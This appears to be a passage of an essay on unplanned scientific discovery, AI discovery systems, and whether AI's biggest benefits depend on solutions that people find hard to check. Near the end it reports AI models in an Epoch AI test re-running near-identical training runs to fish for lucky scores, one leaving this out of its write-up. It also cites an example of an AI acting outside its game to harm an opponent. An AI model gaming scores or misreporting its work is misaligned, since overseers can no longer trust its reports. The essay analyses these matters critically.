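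On average, the reshelving had no measurable effect on how innovative scientists' papers were. Nahm and colleagues called a paper innovative if later authors who cited it tended to stop citing the work it had built on. The effect depended on how open a scientist was, measured by the share of their past citations that went to other fields. After the reshelving, the most open scientists gained 3.3 percentage points over the least open in their chance of publishing an innovative paper, a relative increase of about 8%. Scientists who had published mostly in one field cited fewer unfamiliar journals than before, relative to their colleagues, and gained no such advantage. *Not Quite Equal Odds* likewise reports that the link between how many ideas people produce and how good those ideas are depends on their openness to experience.

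Nahm and colleagues could not find out when 66 of the 115 libraries reshelved their journals and assumed 1981, though the results were similar without those libraries. Also, nobody observed what scientists picked up from the shelves. But the reshelving gave scientists no extra journals and only changed which ones sat next to each other, so the study isolates the effect of exposure fairly well. In the model's terms, reshelving increased the number of distinct things people came across, and only people with a high enough *r* benefited.

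### Programs that look for surprises

Some AI systems now search for surprises directly. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes one that is given a dataset but no research question. The system proposes a hypothesis and asks a language model several times whether it is true. It then writes and runs code to test the hypothesis on the data, shows the model the result, and asks again. The answers give an estimate of the model's belief before the test (the prior) and after it (the posterior). *Bayesian surprise* is the size of the shift between them, calculated as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another.

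A shift counts as a surprise only if it moves the average belief across 50%. Suppose the model answers yes eight times out of ten before the test and once out of ten afterwards. The method adds one imaginary yes and one imaginary no to the answers, so the prior belief is 9/12, or 75%. The posterior pools both rounds of answers, which gives 10/22, or 45%, so the result is a surprise. If the model had answered yes three times after the test, the posterior would have been 12/22, or 55%, and the result would not have counted.

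Agarwal and colleagues tested a system that usually returns to lines of inquiry that have already produced surprises, but sometimes tries neglected ones. They ran it on 21 datasets from biology, economics and other fields, with a limit of 500 hypotheses for each. It found 5 to 29% more surprises than rival search methods with the same limit. People with postgraduate science degrees then judged a sample of the hypotheses, and 67% of those the system had flagged as surprising also surprised them. When the search instead rewarded hypotheses that its model labelled surprising, interesting or useful, the corresponding figures were 11%, 15% and 21%.

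The searches differed much more in how surprising their hypotheses were than in how useful they were. The same judges rated 79% of the Bayesian surprises as useful, and between 78 and 80% of the hypotheses from the other three searches. Testing 500 hypotheses on one dataset will also produce some striking results by chance, and those are likely to be surprising because they are false. The surprises more often came from data that did not support a relationship the model had predicted than from data that supported one it had not predicted.

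One advantage of the method, unrelated to speed, is that it records the model's predictions before each test. Historians trying to work out whether Fleming or Kuhn could have expected their results have no such record, and hindsight bias distorts the discoverers' later accounts.

In *Operationalizing Serendipity*, Yao, Samantray and colleagues (2025) built a system called SciLink to raise the chance of noticing anomalies in a materials laboratory. SciLink analyses microscope images and other measurements, including features unrelated to the original question. It turns its findings into specific claims, searches the literature for each one, and scores its novelty from 1 (textbook knowledge) to 5 (a challenge to established theory). In three demonstrations the scores were only 2 or 3. Other researchers had already reported one of the findings, missing sulphur atoms lined up in a sheet of molybdenum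 disulphide. The developers chose the examples to show how the system works, so the low scores don't mean it failed, but the demonstrations don't show whether it can catch something important. SciLink sometimes over-interprets the data, and its literature search could not read figures, so it might label a finding new when somebody had already published an image of it.

Kosmos, a system from some of the researchers behind Robin, comes closer to testing the effect of volume. A scientist supplies a dataset and a broad objective, and the system runs repeated cycles of reading, analysis and new hypotheses for up to 12 hours. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of valuable findings rose in proportion to the number of cycles, up to the 20 tested. This result relies on seven collaborating groups' judgements of their own projects. In one project, Kosmos analysed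 gene activity in the brains of ageing mice and found that vulnerable nerve cells were losing a family of proteins that keep certain fats on the inner side of the cell membrane. When these fats reach the outside, they mark the cell for removal by the immune system. The scientists who had produced the data had not noticed the protein loss, which also appeared in an independent dataset.

Outside scientists checked 102 statements from Kosmos's reports and found 79.4% accurate overall, but 57.9% accurate among those that combined results into an interpretation. Mitchener and colleagues attribute the lower figure to a tendency to treat statistically significant results as if they were scientifically valuable. A typical run produces three or four accounts of discoveries with about 25 claims each. At the overall accuracy rate, between 15 and 21 of those claims would be wrong, and an expert would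 have to find them. Running more cycles produces more findings, but people then have more work to do in deciding which ones matter.

### Robots at the bench

Robotic laboratories have so far produced their most convincing results when people specified what to improve. In 2020 a mobile robot at the University of Liverpool ran 688 experiments in eight days, varying ten ingredients, and found a mixture that used light to make hydrogen from water six times as well as the starting mixtures. In 2023 the A-Lab in Berkeley reported making 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Chemists who re-examined the data concluded that none of the 41 was new, mainly because the automated analysis had mistaken disordered versions of known compounds for new ordered ones.

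The essay *The Prepared Mind* argues that automated laboratories will miss the discoveries nobody planned. Its main example is David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's work in 1958. They were recording from single cells in the part of a cat's brain that handles vision, and for about a month the spots of light they projected had no effect. Then a cell fired rapidly as they slid a glass slide into the projector. It was responding to the faint shadow of the slide's edge, but only at certain angles. This was the first evidence that these cells detect the orientation of lines. Automation is meant to make every run the same, so a well-designed machine would have eliminated the shadow.

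The essay also draws on the AI researchers Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who found that programs rewarded for getting closer to an ambitious goal often fail to reach it, while programs rewarded only for doing something new sometimes reach it. An automated laboratory can also go wrong without anyone knowing. Michelle Lee, who runs a laboratory robotics company, describes returning to find something growing in a sample that should have stayed empty.

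These objections hold for a laboratory that optimises one number and discards its other results, but not for every automated laboratory. In 2011 Andrew McNally, Christopher Prier and David MacMillan at Princeton used an automated system to mix chemicals that had no known reaction with each other, and checked for any new product. They found a useful new way to make a group of compounds common in medicines. They had planned the aim and the method but had not foreseen the reaction. In the model's terms, they had made the trials as different as possible and recorded more than one outcome.

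In the essay, the roboticist Ken Goldberg also replies that more experiments create more opportunities for something odd to happen, and that a language model can describe what is surprising about a result when prompted. People set a low standard for noticing surprises. Goodspeed's companion, for instance, threw aside an X-ray plate five years before Röntgen's discovery. If a machine keeps its raw data, people can at least search it later for what was missed, as they did with Hubble's archive.

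The neuroscientist Stuart Firestein argues in the essay that scientists learn to notice oddities through years of tedious and often failed work at the bench, so a laboratory that hands this work to robots may eventually have nobody left who can tell when a result is interesting. This is the essay's hardest argument to test. A graduate student quoted there complains that the manual work leaves her no time to think. The library study is slight evidence against Firestein, because younger scientists used the unfamiliar journals more than those with long careers did. The evidence is only slight because finding a journal on a shelf is much easier than recognising that a shadow on a screen has made a brain cell fire.

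## Whether AI-driven progress must rely on unanticipated solutions

The history of surprising discoveries bears on how much freedom people should give AI systems in research. One argument leads from that history to a worry about safety:

1. The greatest benefits of AI will come from major advances, such as cures for cancer.
2. Many major advances of the past came by routes nobody had foreseen.
3. Advances made with AI will resemble past ones in this respect.
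4. AI can therefore deliver its greatest benefits only by finding *unanticipated solutions*, meaning routes to a stated aim that the people who set the aim had not described and would not have listed.
5. People find such solutions harder to check before they act on them.

Anyone who accepts all five points has to choose between getting AI's greatest benefits and limiting AI to plans that people can fully vet in advance. Showing that AI will sometimes find unanticipated solutions is much easier than showing that it must find them to deliver its greatest benefits.

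### Where the argument comes from

Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, discuss what they call hard tasks, using curing cancer as their main example. Such a task allows an enormous number of courses of action, very few of which succeed, and it requires many different skills, including some the AI never learned in training. People can state the goal, such as a treatment that removes every cancer cell without otherwise harming the patient, but they cannot list the steps. Barnett and Gillen argue that the obstacles are "not predictable in advance", so the AI has to work out a response to each one as it appears. They accept that an AI without this ability can be useful, for example by writing simple code, but they don't think it could speed up research dramatically.

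Their examples of work on this scale differ in how much people foresaw. The Human Genome Project and the Apollo programme met many unexpected obstacles, but their planners had described the main steps. Modern microbiology is also on the list, and nobody could have planned it in the 1670s, when Antonie van Leeuwenhoek first saw bacteria. An unpredictable obstacle doesn't always need an unanticipated solution. When Andrew Moyer could not get an ingredient for growing penicillin, he used corn-steep liquor instead, and the rest of the plan stayed the same.

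The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls agents "cognitively uncontainable" when people cannot foresee their strategies, as Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* explains. One cause is that the agents are more skilled than people. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could play chess as well as Deep Blue. The problem disappears in a very simple game such as noughts and crosses, which people can also play perfectly.

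*Strong* uncontainability means that people would not recognise a strategy as successful even if they saw it beforehand. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted a cooler house might understand a plan to run river water over its surfaces. But they would not see from a drawing of an air conditioner that it would cool the house, because they would not know that a fluid absorbs heat when it evaporates and releases it when a machine compresses it.

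The example only works if the air conditioner stays switched off and nobody explains it, because anyone standing in front of a running one would feel that it worked. But a demonstration can prove a benefit in minutes and still leave a serious harm undetected for decades. Chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons around 1930 as safe replacements for poisonous refrigerants, and Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned only in 1974 that these chemicals could destroy the ozone layer.

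Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, discuss AI that keeps producing new things without a fixed goal. They imagine an observer who tries to predict the system's future outputs from those seen so far. The system is open-ended if it meets two conditions:

- Novelty: for any future output, the system will eventually produce a later one that the observer, with today's knowledge, would find even harder to predict.
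- Learnability: an observer who has seen more of the outputs predicts later ones better.

A system that meets the first condition is unpredictable by definition. Sheth and colleagues contrast it with a system trained to earn a stated reward, whose designers can at least expect it to do things that score well. Their argument therefore applies to an AI that chooses what to look for. An AI asked to prove a particular theorem would normally fall outside the definition, even if its proof is strange. Sheth and colleagues also believe that open-ended search is the key to problems nobody can solve by pursuing a specified objective, but the definition cannot show how many valuable problems are like that.

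### Which past surprises are relevant

Published counts of unplanned discoveries don't reliably show what share of advances came from unanticipated solutions. Many of the best-known cases don't belong in that category, including iproniazid, sildenafil and minoxidil, which turned out to help with problems other than the ones they were meant to solve. A company that wants AI to make discoveries like these needs a system that reports results outside its assigned task, but the system doesn't need to be free to pursue its aim by any route.

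The gene-editing tool biologists had been looking for came from an unexpected source, the bacterial immune system. Physicists likewise found high-temperature superconductors among the oxides, where few had expected them. An AI limited to the routes that most experts had listed beforehand would probably miss some important advances.

Fluoxetine, CT and the Salk vaccine brought very large benefits by routes their developers had largely described in advance. The vaccine also needed an unplanned experiment with polio virus, but an AI that worked only on the foreseen part of the work would still have been worth having.

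### Known routes, followed faster

Google DeepMind has chosen many of its scientific projects by starting from a known problem. Kohli (2026), in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, writes that his team looks for "root node" problems, whose solution would make many later discoveries possible. One was predicting a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Scientists had worked on this problem for about 50 years, they could measure success by comparing a predicted shape with the real one, and decades of laboratory work had supplied training examples.

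AlphaFold 2 largely solved the problem in 2020. Its design was new, but its users knew what a correct answer would look like, and the organisers of a regular contest tested it on proteins whose shapes they had not yet published. DeepMind has since released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and more than three million scientists have used them. Kohli runs the programme he is describing, and the number of users is evidence of demand, not of cures. Even so, AlphaFold 2 is strong evidence that AI can make a major advance on a problem people chose, with results they could check.

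AI can also bring large benefits by shortening ordinary work. A treatment that arrives in five years instead of 15 helps everyone who falls ill in between, even if it is exactly what researchers had planned. But researchers who follow a known route faster will also reach its unexpected obstacles sooner, so speeding up planned work doesn't avoid surprises entirely.

### Amodei's claim about missed discoveries

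Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* supports the first point in the argument. He estimates that biology has perhaps one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, and that these discoveries drive more than half of the field's progress. He guesses that AI could make them at least ten times as often, so 50 to 100 years of progress would take 5 to 10 years.

Amodei gives three reasons for thinking that intelligence matters more here than random search. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people several times. Many discoveries could have come years earlier. And the successful projects were often small ones that few people had thought promising.

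Each of these reasons has a weakness. A scientist who has made one discovery gets more money and better colleagues, which would help with the next even if the first had been luck. Nobody keeps a list of the small projects that failed, so we can't tell how often such projects succeed. CRISPR, Amodei's example of a late discovery, is weaker than he suggests, because for most of the delay biologists did not know that it was part of bacterial immunity.

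Recent work in computer science fits his claim better. In 2026 an Anthropic model found faster algorithms for several standard problems, including computing the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. Many specialists had conjectured that much faster algorithms did not exist. The model used an approach that a researcher in the field had suggested to students years before. One of those students had tried it with different mathematical ingredients.

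If Amodei is right, an AI that finds many discoveries experts overlooked for years will often give its users unanticipated solutions, because those experts would not have listed them in advance. But people can usually follow a discovery they could have made themselves, so these solutions would be unexpected but not strongly uncontainable. After biologists showed in 2012 how to direct Cas9, for example, others could see why it might be useful.

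### Surprising facts and surprising actions

Research can reveal an unexpected fact about nature without the researcher doing anything unexpected. The pocket that Kevan Shokat's group found in the KRAS protein was a surprise, but anyone could have read and approved the group's list of test molecules beforehand. An AI running the same test would have made the same discovery while doing only what its users had agreed to.

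Much of the uncertainty in biology is about facts that have to be found by experiment. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei, McCarty points out that biologists cannot say whether a gene moved from a cress plant into *E. coli* will produce a working protein until they try it. He also quotes Sam Rodriques, the head of FutureHouse, whose laboratory spent six months finding out that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket was ruining an experiment. Greater intelligence would not have removed the need for such experiments, and their results would surprise an AI's users even if the users had approved every step.

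Arbital gives a fanciful example of the other kind of surprise. A program that plays noughts and crosses cannot beat a competent person unless it turns its own circuits into a radio, reaches the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent. The game is fully understood, so all the danger comes from actions outside it.

However, unexpected facts can force unplanned actions, and Barnett and Gillen's argument is most convincing on this point. They describe a designer of a fusion rocket who tests the steel, finds it poor, and has to renegotiate or change supplier. On a project lasting years, this could happen thousands of times, and people who insisted on approving each change would lose much of the speed they wanted from AI.

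Users can limit what an AI does without predicting its every action, though. A company can let its buyers change supplier whenever they need to and still forbid bribery. It could give an AI similar rules, which would permit some kinds of action, require approval for others and ban the rest. Whether the AI would follow the rules is a separate and serious problem, but the rules would allow it to make unexpected discoveries.

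### Old questions with new answers

AI made many unexpected advances in mathematics in 2026, mostly on questions that people had asked long before. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and in October released results on 372 of them. OpenAI described 63% of these as full solutions. For 42%, it also supplied a complete proof for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language.

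One of the results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture implies that, for many problems of finding the best arrangement or schedule, getting even slightly closer to the best answer than the standard method does is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computing. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes messages from the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years. She wrote that the new proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", meaning a way of encoding information so that a test can detect errors in it. The paper was so badly written that she needed AI to help her read it.

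Moshkovitz had never doubted that the conjecture was true, although many of her colleagues had. The aim and the finding were therefore foreseen, and researchers had already worked out many of the consequences, so only the route to the proof was new. She still thought a more natural proof might exist, based on a known code. Human researchers were also making progress. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three who hurried to publish a milestone of their own when they heard rumours of the AI proof.

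In another case, the reported answer went against expectations. Multiplying two tables of numbers, each with *n* rows and *n* columns, takes about *n*³ multiplications by the method taught in schools. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it in about *n*^2.81, and by 2024 others had reduced the exponent to about 2.37. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. OpenAI says its models found a method with an exponent of 9/4 in October and proved in November that no method can do better. For tables with 10,000 rows, ignoring constant factors, the school method takes a trillion multiplications, while an exponent of 9/4 gives a billion and an exponent of 2 would give 100 million.

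The model proved the limit by contradiction. If a faster method existed, it could repeatedly shrink a network that tests whether all the items in a list are different. The network would end up smaller than a minimum size that the model had proved separately, so no faster method can exist.

People could check these surprises soon after seeing them. Several mathematicians proved the October result again in their own ways, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explained it within three weeks of the result's release. Lean had also checked the value of the exponent. With any Lean check, people still have to make sure the formal statement matches what they meant, and Leech and colleagues noted on 10 October that nobody had yet done this for OpenAI's collection.

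Other results came out as expected. In 2009, Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis proposed a conjecture that implies a limit on how much quantum computers can speed up answering yes-or-no questions about random data. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, reported that their prediction was right.

On the way to its main result, the model in the matrix paper also proved, without being asked, that a circuit that tests whether all the items in a list are different must grow faster than the list. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, relays a *New Scientist* report that researchers had been unable to prove such a bound since the early 1970s. OpenAI had not pointed out the result, and two outside researchers, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, noticed it when they read the paper. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4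 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) then supplied a computer-checked link between the model's networks and ordinary circuits.

This is what Yaqub calls network-emergent serendipity, with an AI as the researcher who misses the significance of a result. It also supports the worry about checking. Zamir called the paper long and obfuscated, and if its owners could overlook a valuable result in it, an AI's users could overlook a dangerous step in a plan that was just as hard to read.

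### When checking is slow

AI has done less well where an idea takes longer to test. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked two AI models to invent a better way of training a language model that had already learned from a large amount of text. Epoch AI judged their methods against SDPO, a recent human method that neither model had seen. Each model had 3,000 hours on specialised chips to try its ideas.

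OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement, after an adjustment for its slower training, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Newer models, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, did better but still did not match SDPO, so part of the difficulty was probably in making the idea work. The test covers only one human method, but it shows that a clear aim and a measurable score were not enough for the models to match that method.

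Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to get a lucky score. If the scores of identical runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points too high on average. Fable 5 wrote that its repeats were intended "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol did not mention its repeats in its write-up. The models therefore took actions their users did not want without discovering anything new, and people had to check everything the models reported.

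The proof checker Lean rejects a wrong proof however well the model describes it. Testing a training method takes many runs to distinguish improvement from luck, and testing a drug takes years of trials. Sheth and colleagues argue that an open-ended system cannot have speed, novelty and safety at once. There is less need to trade one for another where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics, but in medicine people usually have to give up some speed.

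Doctors can test a treatment they did not expect or do not understand, as they did with nitrogen mustard. Familiar methods can also be dangerous. The RSV vaccine of the 1960s followed Salk's method and still made the disease worse. Surprise makes checking harder mainly when people cannot safely try a plan on a small scale first and have to judge it by reading it. Doctors can give a new drug to a few volunteers before millions of people take it, but an organism released into the wild may be impossible to recall.

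| Advance | Aim | Route foreseen? | Finding foreseen? | Use foreseen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Predict the shapes of proteins | Partly, by learning from known shapes | Yes | Yes |
| Unique Games Conjecture | Prove or disprove it | No | Yes, though experts disagreed | Yes, its consequences for other problems |
| Matrix multiplication exponent | Find its value | No | No, many expected 2 | Yes, in the theory of algorithms |
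| Circuit bound in the matrix paper | Prove the matrix result | No | Sought since the 1970s, but not in this work | Yes, in the theory of circuits |
| Epoch AI's test | Improve the training of language models | No, the models chose their own methods | No, neither model matched the human method | Yes, but not achieved |
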